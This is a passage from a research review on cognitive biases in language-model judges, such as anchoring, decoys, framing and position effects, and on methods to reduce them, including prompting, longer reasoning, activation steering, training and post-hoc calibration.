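- Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label what tutors were doing in 1,881 chat messages. Asking a model to check its own label nearly doubled its agreement with the reference labels, after correction for chance. Checking another model's label raised agreement by 37% on average, but some pairs of models did worse.
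- In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges gave high ratings to answers known to be correct 73.3% of the time. When they could see the benchmark's correct answer, the figure rose to 97.5%.
- Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, showed GPT-5.4 another answer with its score as a guide to the scale. This raised accuracy by one or two points from 71.7%, but made almost no difference once they averaged eight scores per answer.

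In the tutoring study, Ahtisham and colleagues did not ask the models to label the messages a second time with the first label hidden, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. Gemini also helped produce the reference labels, which may have favoured its own verdicts.

A sound judge should also respond to where a number comes from. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) sets out a test in which a model estimates a quantity after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt attributes the number either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index is

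[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the number shown to the model has no influence on its estimate, and 1 means the estimate moves fully with that number. If the true value is 100 and a model estimates 110 after seeing 150 and 95 after seeing 67, the index is about 0.18. The index should be close to zero when the numbers are random. It can reasonably be higher when they come from a reliable source, unless the model already knows the answer.

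*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and found that the index depended heavily on what the model already knew. The median was exactly 0 for familiar facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the number in the prompt is the only information available, so using it is arguably rational. Most judging falls between these extremes, because the judge can read the answer it is scoring but cannot be sure how good it is.

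An operator who wants to keep earlier scores in the prompt therefore needs two comparisons. The first uses random scores to measure how far the judge follows uninformative numbers. The second shows the real scores in some cases and hides them in others, to test whether seeing them brings the judge's verdicts closer to human labels.

### Evidence from filters in use

No published study appears to have measured anchoring or threshold priming in a filter while it was making live decisions. The Infobip test comes closest. Its messages, human labels and classifier errors were real, but the researchers ran it outside the live system and added the earlier labels themselves.

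*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a judge that Pinterest regularly uses to measure whether changes to its search engine make the results more relevant. The judge is a language model trained on about 2.6 million human labels. Its grades matched human grades exactly in 73.7% of cases and were within one point on a five-point scale in 91.7%. It grades each item separately, so the other results cannot prime it.

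These checks did not cover anchoring, and the description of each item includes past searches that led many users to engage with it. Those searches may be good evidence of relevance, or they may anchor the judge as an earlier score would and favour items that are already popular. Wang and colleagues still use human labels for experiments that change the ranking model, to avoid potential bias. Pinterest could test for anchoring on past searches by removing them from a random sample of items and checking whether the grades moved closer to the human ones.

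## Debiasing by instruction, reasoning and reframing

An operator who cannot retrain a judge can still change its prompt and the steps it follows before answering. Psychologists have tried the same kinds of changes on people for decades, so their results are a natural place to start.

### What reduces bias in people

Warnings do little to reduce anchoring. In earlier experiments, people's estimates followed an anchor even after researchers had explained the bias and its direction, or had offered a prize for the best estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain this by the facts an anchor brings to mind. A person who has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first looks for reasons why 40,000 might be right, and thinks of a Mercedes. When the person then makes an estimate, facts that fit the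 anchor come to mind most easily. Asking for reasons why the anchor might be wrong brings up facts against it, which a warning does not do.

Mussweiler and colleagues tested whether listing reasons against a suggested number weakens its influence. Their subjects were 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent, asked what it was worth, and mentioned his own guess of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He asked half of the experts for reasons why his guess might be wrong. The guess influenced the estimates, but less so among the experts who had listed reasons against it. The researchers also considered whether politeness might explain the difference, since a mechanic may hesitate to contradict a customer who has not asked for objections. A language model might likewise treat a number in the prompt as its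 user's opinion.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They found that prompting participants to think of such possibilities, a strategy psychologists call "considering the opposite", reduced bias in how people take in new evidence on social issues.

Training can also help, at least for a while. In *Debiasing Decisions*, a single session with a computer game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. An instructional video reduced it by about 19% at both points. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge later tested trained graduate students on a business case about whether to enter a race. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, training made students 29% less likely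 to choose the biased option, and the benefit was as large after six weeks or more as after 11 days.

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that measured the effect of debiasing after at least two weeks. Eleven of them used similar games or videos, and only one tested whether the benefit carried over to a different, realistic task. The paper concluded that there was not enough evidence that such methods substantially improve real-life decisions.

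An operator can include a debiasing instruction in every prompt, so a language model does not have to remember it from one task to the next. The instruction may still fail to transfer, reducing one bias but not another.

### Warnings and joint evaluation

Warnings have a mixed record with models too. The warning about decoys did not reliably help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the instruction to disregard earlier scores helped GPT-4.1 with compliance messages but not with a summary. But *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that a system prompt telling GPT-4o to guard against bias and put quality first raised its accuracy by up to 21% in the worst-affected cases. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing prompts reduced some biases and worsened others. A warning may work better when the bias comes from a phrase the model can identify and ignore. A decoy has no such phrase, because every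 fact about it is true and relevant.

Another option is to change the procedure instead of warning the model. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested joint evaluation, a method from research on people in which someone considers similar decisions together. ChatGPT had to accept or reject six lotteries. Information about how human participants had behaved made its choices more loss-averse. When it answered all six at once instead of one at a time, the information had this effect only where the possible gain and loss were equal and expected value therefore favoured neither answer.

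Evaluating the lotteries jointly goes against the advice for decoys and threshold priming, which is to judge each item alone. It probably helped because the lotteries formed a series, and seeing the whole series makes it easier to apply one rule throughout. When items compete with each other, showing them side by side allows a decoy to work.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models can reason at length before answering, and users can limit that reasoning to a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing effects in people to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If the same is true of models, more reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

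The experiment used 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan), availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing feature, and the models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing reasoning with non-reasoning versions in each family, and set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. With ten answers to each version at each setting, the experiment took 12,350 calls. The bias score was

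s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the biasing feature, and n is the number of options. The sign k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If a high anchor raises the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 7, s is 0.2.

The limits poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per call.

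| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 did practically the same amount of reasoning at all three positive limits, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even at a limit of zero. Kraishan therefore analysed how many tokens the models actually used, and used the non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen as the zero point for those families.

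Reasoning did not reduce the bias. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, was 0.031 higher with reasoning than without (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The non-reasoning versions averaged between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the families, so the interval is consistent with a reduction of at most about 4%. The bias also did not reliably shrink in any model as it used more tokens. Claude provides the cleanest test because its reasoning grew longer as the reasoning limit rose, but only to about 600 tokens. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

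Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Framing reliably shifted them in the opposite direction, with an average of −0.336. Loss aversion had the largest average in magnitude, −0.586, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the confidence interval includes zero. Kraishan suggests that a model that simply maximised expected value would produce this reversal. If so, the two versions of those scenarios differ in something that should affect the choice, and the score counts some correct answers as bias. This weakens the overall comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, but not the anchoring result, which appeared in all seven models.

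Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the original effect. With so few scenarios, the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

Other experiments also give little reason to rely on reasoning. Sun and colleagues described a purchase as either a treat or an ordinary one, and tested four Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of the description in any of them, and significantly increased it in the 8 and 14 billion parameter models. Some of this increase could be reasonable, because a model that reasons about why someone is shopping may give more weight to the purpose. Model size made no consistent difference. The two larger Qwen models were less sensitive to the description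 than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest.

That excuse does not apply to position effects. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. For each model they estimated α, the amount that being listed first adds to an option's log-odds. The first option's share between two equally attractive portfolios is then 1/(1 + e^−α), which gives these figures:

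| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% |

With reasoning, the position effect (α) grew in three models, while in Qwen3 it reversed to favour the second option and became stronger. Reasoning also made all four models respond more strongly to returns, so a larger α might only reflect firmer choices in general. Dividing each model's α by its weight on expected return shows roughly how much extra return would offset the position effect. This amount rose from about 4 percentage points to 14 for Llama, almost the full range of returns in the experiment, from 4 to 6 for Ministral, from 3 to 8 for Gemma, and from 1 to 2 for Qwen3. Position therefore also gained influence relative to expected return. All four are small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

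Written reasoning might fail to correct a bias because it leaves out what caused the bias. Kraishan cites earlier experiments in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

### Rewriting the question in the opposite frame

Considering the opposite gives a person specific material to think about, whereas a longer reasoning limit gives a model only more room. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, designed a procedure that supplies such material for framing effects. Suppose that a text says only that a man and a woman took a maths test, and the question is who did badly. DeFrame would work like this:

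1. The model gives an initial answer, perhaps "the woman".
2. It identifies the question's framing as negative and rewrites it in the opposite frame: "Who did well?"
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline, such as "Do not infer ability from gender, and answer 'unknown' unless the text gives the results."
4. It revises its initial answer according to the guideline, and now answers "unknown".

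Lim and colleagues measured framing disparity, the bias score on positively framed questions minus the score on negatively framed ones. A score of 0 means no bias. On disability questions in BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.9 with positive framing and 13.1 with negative framing, a disparity of about −12. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the average size of the disparity on BBQ by 92% and the bias score by 93%, but it needs four calls per question instead of one.

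They also added the parts of the procedure one at a time. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Procedure | Bias score, disability | Disparity, disability | Disparity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer only | 7.0 | −12.3 | −3.9 |
| With revision | 1.5 | 2.1 | −5.1 |
| With guideline and revision | 0.5 | 3.4 | −2.8 |
| Full procedure | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.5 |

Revising the answer was enough on its own to remove more than three-quarters of the bias on disability questions. Adding the opposite frame nearly eliminated the disparity on disability but had little effect on the one on gender. On another benchmark, which measures how often models give harmful answers to open-ended questions, the full procedure reduced the same model's disparity only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

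The BBQ figures are also limited because Lim and colleagues used only questions for which the text gave too little information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would have scored perfectly but been useless as a judge. An operator would also need to test the procedure on questions where the text contains the answer.

### Five interventions from psychology

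*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts a programme that psychologists developed to help people break habits of prejudice. It turns each of the programme's five interventions into three steps that a model can follow.

| Intervention | Steps |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognise the stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong, replace it with a neutral or evidence-based view |
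| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognise the stereotype, imagine a person who defies it, add concrete details about that person |
| Individuation | Attend to the individual, gather details about them, adjust the judgment |
| Perspective-taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, simulate their thoughts and feelings, take these into account in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good interaction with a member of the group, describe it, use it to challenge the stereotype |

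In the paper's example of individuation, the model responds to the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders. It notes that the claim is a judgment about a group, cites Angela Merkel's 16 years as German chancellor and her reputation for steadiness, and concludes that individual evidence is a fairer basis for judging leadership.

Raj and colleagues gave models these steps in three ways. SHOW puts the intervention in the prompt, with or without a worked example. TRAIN fine-tunes the model on 500 examples of biased statements and step-by-step responses, mixed with 100 general examples so that it does not train only on debiasing tasks. REVISE lets the model answer freely, then has it apply the three steps to its own answer.

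They compared these methods with 11 others on three models from the Llama and Qwen families, using five benchmarks of social bias. REVISE alone and TRAIN combined with REVISE had the top two average ranks on every model, while TRAIN alone was much less effective than REVISE. The best results had a mean bias of 2% and 90% accuracy on reasoning questions. Some other methods reached a similarly low bias but lost much of their accuracy. Training on gender examples alone reduced bias on other dimensions, such as age or religion, by up to 14.8 percentage points.

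All five interventions worked about equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, although they ask the model to do quite different things. Raj and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the general approach rather than any one intervention. A simpler possibility is that much of it comes from giving the model a second look at its answer, which also accounted for most of the benefit on disability questions in DeFrame. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a control condition in which the model revises its answer without any of the five interventions.

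Neither method has an obvious use against decoys, because both target social bias. DebiasItYourself typically starts by finding a stereotype or a judgment about a group, but the three nurses' files contain neither, and nothing in them is false. The nearest equivalent of DeFrame's opposite frame would be to remove one candidate, have the model choose again, and ask it to reconcile the two answers. This takes few extra comparisons with three candidates, but with 50, the operator would have to know which one to remove or run 50 extra comparisons.

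### Averaging over orderings

Averaging over orderings can correct for position bias without relying on the model to detect it. The operator runs the same comparison with the items in different orders and averages the results. If being listed first adds α to an option's log-odds, and d is the judge's real preference for A over B, then the log-odds of A over B are d + α with A first and d − α with B first, which average to d.

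The nurse example shows what this does and doesn't remove. It assumes that the judge has no real preference between A and B, that whichever of the two comes earlier gains 0.4 in log-odds, and that the decoy C adds 0.5 to A's log-odds. The table gives the log-odds of A over B.

| Candidates | A before B | B before A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| A, B and C | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

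The position effect cancels because swapping the candidates reverses its direction. The decoy effect remains because C helps A in both orders. After averaging, the judge still prefers A by about 62 to 38.

Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds gives a slightly different answer. With d and α both equal to 1, A's share is 88% when A is listed first and 50% when A is listed second, for an average of 69%. Without a position effect, A's share would be 73%. The average still favours the right candidate but understates the preference.

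Averaging matters most for close decisions. In seven open models that Buchanan and Foster tested, position never determined the choice when one portfolio had higher return and lower risk. It determined 14% of choices when higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. Repeating only the cases that look close would save money, but a strong position effect can make a close case look clear.

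The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 6 for three items to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the list, so that ABC becomes BCA and then CAB, requires fewer orders. Each item then appears once in every position, but B never comes immediately before A. That could matter for decoys, because in people the attraction effect was weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. Random orders avoid this fixed pattern, though a small sample of them may not put each item in every position equally often.

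### Remedies tested on decoys

Few of these remedies have been tested against the decoy effect. In their hiring experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov averaged results over all six orders of the candidates, and the decoy effect remained, as the nurse example would suggest. Their changes to the prompt did not reliably reduce it either.

Buchanan and Foster ran a related test with newer models, correcting for order. They added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, so it was not a decoy in the strict sense. On an index where 1 means that the odds between the original two did not change, the 12 models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50. The result confirms that correcting for order does not make a judge ignore an irrelevant option. Asking Jev about each label separately nearly eliminated the influence of added options but reduced accuracy,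 and those options were not true decoys either.

No published trial appears to have tested considering the opposite, a higher reasoning limit, DeFrame or DebiasItYourself on a true decoy. Reasoning is worth testing despite its poor record on other biases, because writing out the nurses' totals shows that A and B tie and that C is worse. The hiring experiment allowed only one-letter answers, which ruled this out. A model that can write out the sums might resist the decoy, at least when the qualifications are numbers and the criteria have stated weights. With whole résumés, it would first have to judge each qualification's worth, and the decoy could influence that judgment too.

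## Debiasing by training, internal steering and a second judge

Changing a prompt does not change the judge itself. An operator with more access or a larger budget can retrain the judge, alter its internal calculations while it runs, correct its verdicts afterwards, or have a second model check them. How much of a bias retraining can remove depends partly on which stage of training produced it.

### Where the biases come from

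Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant. Fine-tuning includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers. It often also includes training on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

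*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared three families of early models before and after fine-tuning. It tested for the decoy effect, the certainty effect (a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher expected value) and belief bias (a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). Its bias score is the share of answers that pick the target when the biasing feature is present, minus the share that do when it is absent.

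| Bias | GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, more expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

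The certainty effect and belief bias grew in all three families. The decoy results are mixed. When a decoy was added, Flan-T5 chose cheaper targets more often and more expensive ones less often, by about the same amount. This looks more like a shift toward cheap products than a decoy effect.

The low scores before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. Random choices would give a decoy score of −0.17, because there are three options instead of two, and GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17. Random answers would also give scores of zero for certainty and belief. Fine-tuning may therefore have revealed some of these biases by making the models able to answer the question at all.

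A 2025 follow-up from the same group, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping fine-tuning data between models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. If that is right, a developer who only fine-tunes on a different set of ordinary instructions should not expect the biases to disappear.

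Pretraining text contains many records of people's choices, and models may copy the choices without the reasons for them. *Mimicry without understanding* made this argument in August 2026, based on experiments with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. In one, the prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice is not evidence that people like Tenits more, since 12 is more than 11. Both models still favoured Tenits when they chose between a lottery and a sure payment. In another experiment, reports that people were loss-averse made the models more loss-averse, and the size of the reported sample (43 people or 10,583) made no significant difference.

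The models copied the behaviour even when it was labelled as a bias. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract of a research review that put the figure for people at 1.96, and 1.04 times as heavily after reading an abstract that put it at 1.07. But the prompt had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this copying came from following that instruction. The experiments also changed only what the models read in the prompt, not their training. They make it plausible that training on research papers about biases teaches models those biases, but they do not test it.

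### A debiasing prompt that helped and harmed

*CogBias*, from April 2026, tested debiasing prompts and an internal intervention on the same four groups of biases. It tested the prompts on three 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A typical instruction told the model to think carefully and rely only on objective facts.

| Group | Example | Change with the prompt (percentage points) |
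|---|---|---|
| Response | Picking the first option in an opinion poll | Position independence +40.5 |
| Social | Assuming a stereotype when the text gives no answer | Accuracy +5.9 |
| Information processing | Preferring the first of two answers | Accuracy −1.1, position independence −0.9 |
| Judgment | Anchoring, sunk costs | Accuracy −4.4 |

The large gain comes with a complication. If p is the share of questions on which the model picks the first option, position independence is

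1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The debiasing version of the poll questions also shuffled the options, which can raise this score by itself. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", wherever that option appears. If that option is always listed first, p is 1 and position independence is 0. If the three options are shuffled, p falls to about a third and the score rises to about 0.67, although the model's answers are the same. The experiment cannot separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of the instruction.

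The average for judgment biases hides large differences between them. Accuracy means giving the same answer as without the biasing feature. The prompt raised accuracy from 18% to 24% for framing, but lowered it from 43% to 22% for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards. Accuracy could also fall without any increase in the bias if the prompt changed how the model answered such questions in general.

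### Subtracting a bias from a model's activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that goes with a bias, and then push the activations the other way while the model works. This is called activation steering. The procedure in *CogBias* has three steps:

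1. Write many pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt in a pair says that earlier examples are a reliable guide to future performance, and the other says that they are not.
2. Record the activations for each prompt and subtract the average for the second kind from the average for the first. The difference, v, is the bias direction.
3. While the model answers new questions, replace its activations h at a chosen layer with h − αv, where α sets the strength.

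Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages for the two kinds of prompt are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering with a strength of 1.5 subtracts (1.5, 0), so an activation of (4, 2) becomes (2.5, 2). The second number stays the same because the two averages did not differ on it.

A direction that separates two sets of prompts may not represent a bias. In a first attempt, only one prompt in each pair contained a debiasing instruction. A simple classifier told the two kinds apart more than 99% of the time, even from the earliest layer, because it could detect the instruction itself. The matched prompts were meant to solve this, and classifiers still separated them with 94% to nearly 100% accuracy. But these prompts give opposite advice, so the direction may reflect the advice more than the bias.

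The headline result is that steering cut the share of biased answers by 26–32% in Llama and Qwen. The paper also reports that Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 tests of general ability, but that result comes from much weaker steering. These are the settings at which it measured the cost:

| Model and biases | Strength (α) | Reduction in bias | Change in general ability (points) |
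|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all four groups | 0.1 | 5–9% | −0.9 to +0.3 |
| Qwen, judgment | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 |

Llama needed steering strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 to reach the headline reduction in bias. In an early check on ten questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5. No reported setting combined a 26–32% reduction in bias with a small loss of ability.

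The control experiment is a bigger problem for steering. Steering along random directions reduced the share of biased answers by an amount statistically indistinguishable from the reduction with the bias directions, in all eight combinations of model and bias group. In three of the eight, the random directions reduced it slightly more. Directions found for one group of biases also worked about as well on the other groups. A general disturbance of the model's calculations would explain both results and the loss of ability.

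### Bias directions inside judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues found much more specific directions. They had seven models rate answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score in every judge, by 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 and by as much as 0.94 in Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect on average, though in Llama 3.1 8B a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered the score.

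Xu and colleagues then compared activations in three open models for the same answer with and without a cue, using cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score. Adding the resulting direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score, as the cue had done. Subtracting it when the cue was present returned the score to near its original level. Random directions of the same length moved scores less than a tenth as much.

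Each direction was only partly specific to its bias. The direction for a different bias had less than half the effect of the matching one, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. A judge's internal response to a bad review, for example, therefore seems to overlap with its response to an author's bad reputation.

The contrast with *CogBias* probably stems from how each study found its directions. Xu and colleagues started from cues that had changed a judge's scores, while *CogBias* started from advice about whether to trust a mental shortcut. Xu and colleagues also limited the strength of steering so that at least 93% of outputs remained valid and the ranking of answers stayed largely the same. Differences in models and tasks may have contributed too.

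They present steering as a way to test what causes the biased scores, not as a remedy. The directions may be more useful as a warning system. A simple classifier based on them predicted which scores a cue would lower on three sets of questions that were not used to build it. Given one lowered score and one unaffected score, it would pick out the lowered one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. An operator could send the flagged cases to a person without altering the judge.

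### Training on attractive wrong answers

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for biased judges and a training method. The test, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases. Seven concern an answer's style: its length, references to authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery of the user, emotional tone and specific-looking details. Two concern the surrounding text: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and the words "wait, wait, wait" before the second answer, as if it were a correction. The remaining three are position, gender and race.

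Each item starts with two answers that people have already ranked. For the style biases, a language model adds the attractive feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. The measure, called the bias sensitivity rate, is then

(verdicts that were right before and wrong after) / (verdicts that were right before)

If a judge ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and gets 20 of those 80 wrong after the change, its rate is 25%. Leaving out the pairs it misjudged before the change helps separate bias from lack of skill. Among the judges tested, rates ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge.

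However, the rate doesn't count switches from wrong to right. Claude made 291 of these and 384 from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Some of the switching may come from ordinary instability or from the rewriting itself, and a repeat run on unchanged items would help measure how much.

For training, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write further wrong answers that displayed a chosen bias feature, and discarded any that were better than the right answer. They trained judges that write out a verdict, first on about 100 examples of reasoning per bias and then on new pairs, where the judge received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and lost half a point for a badly formatted one.

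Judges that only return a score need a different procedure. Let s be the score of an answer. Training tries to raise this share for the right answer:

e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the right answer and all the wrong ones)

This is Luce's choice rule with weights of e^(s/τ), where s is an answer's score and τ was 0.5. If the right answer scores 2, an ordinary wrong answer 1 and a confident-sounding wrong answer 2, the right answer's share is 47%. If training then lowers the confident-sounding answer's score to 0, the right answer's share rises to 87%.

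| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after adding bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| | With biased wrong answers | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores only | Ordinary pairs | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| | With biased wrong answers | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

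The new training data cut bias sensitivity by about half for the first judge and by 70% for the second, compared with ordinary training. On four general tests of judging, the first judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than it did with ordinary training.

But the last column shows that, after this training, both judges were more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. An unbiased judge should do equally well on both, provided that the changes don't affect quality. In the training data, an answer with added flattery or a very confident tone was always wrong, so the judges may have learned to treat these features as signs of a bad answer, which would be a bias in the opposite direction. The test cannot detect this for the style biases because it always adds the attractive feature to the worse answer. Adding the same features to the better answer would show whether the trained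 judges now penalise them.

### Correcting verdicts afterwards

An operator who cannot retrain a judge can still correct its output. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as misplaced confidence on a particular group of comparisons. For example, suppose the first answer is much longer in 100 comparisons, and the judge assigns 80% confidence to the first answer being better in each. If people prefer the first answer in only 65 of them, the judge is overconfident by 15 percentage points on this group.

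More formally, let Y be 1 when people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's confidence in it. The bias on a group is the largest absolute value, over several bands of confidence, of

average of (Y − f) within the group and the band

Separate bands are needed because a judge could be overconfident at 80% and underconfident at 60%, and the two errors would cancel out in a single average. The paper's method, CaLLM, is designed to bring these errors close to zero for many groups at once, which is called multicalibration. It learns from comparisons that people have labelled. For each comparison, it uses the judge's stated confidence and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the difference between the two texts. It then searches for patterns in which confidence is too high or too low and adjusts for them.

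CaLLM does not need a list of biases. On five datasets, without being given the answers' lengths or the names of the models that wrote them, it reduced errors related to position by a median of 64%, to length by 60%, and to the judge's preference for its own model family by 46%. The best figures for earlier methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Part of CaLLM's advantage comes from the human labels, which most of the earlier methods do not use, but it also beat methods that used the labels to apply a single correction to all comparisons.

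CaLLM improved further when it received information about a specific bias. Adding each answer's relative length reduced length-related errors by about another third. On one of the smaller datasets, two methods designed for position bias beat CaLLM until it also received the answers' positions.

If the people who wrote the labels preferred long answers regardless of quality, the corrected judge will too. The method may also miss a bias that the embedding doesn't capture, or one that affects only a small group of cases. Because it works from observed errors, it does not establish that length or position caused them.

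### A second model as auditor

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can correct another by reading its reasoning. The first model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Each prompt contained one of four misleading cues: a claim that most people chose a particular option, an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. The second model received the same prompt along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, but no instruction to look for bias, and gave the final answer.

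Accuracy was 88.4% when each cue had its best auditor, chosen on a separate set of questions, and 80.5% without an audit. Using GPT-4o, the best single auditor, for all four cues raised accuracy to only 82.4%. Most of the gain therefore depended on matching the auditor to the bias, which requires knowing in advance which bias a prompt contains. An operator might know that an input field always holds the user's opinion, but usually cannot foresee every misleading remark in a web page.

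A model that resists a cue can still fail to correct another model's mistake. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model on three of the four cues. Working alone, it answered 87.5% of questions correctly when the prompt claimed majority support for an option, and 82% when it cited experts. When auditing Qwen, it reached only 40% and 50%. One possible reason is that the auditor sees a full argument for the wrong answer as well as the original cue. A model might dismiss a bare claim about the majority but accept the same conclusion when it comes with reasons.

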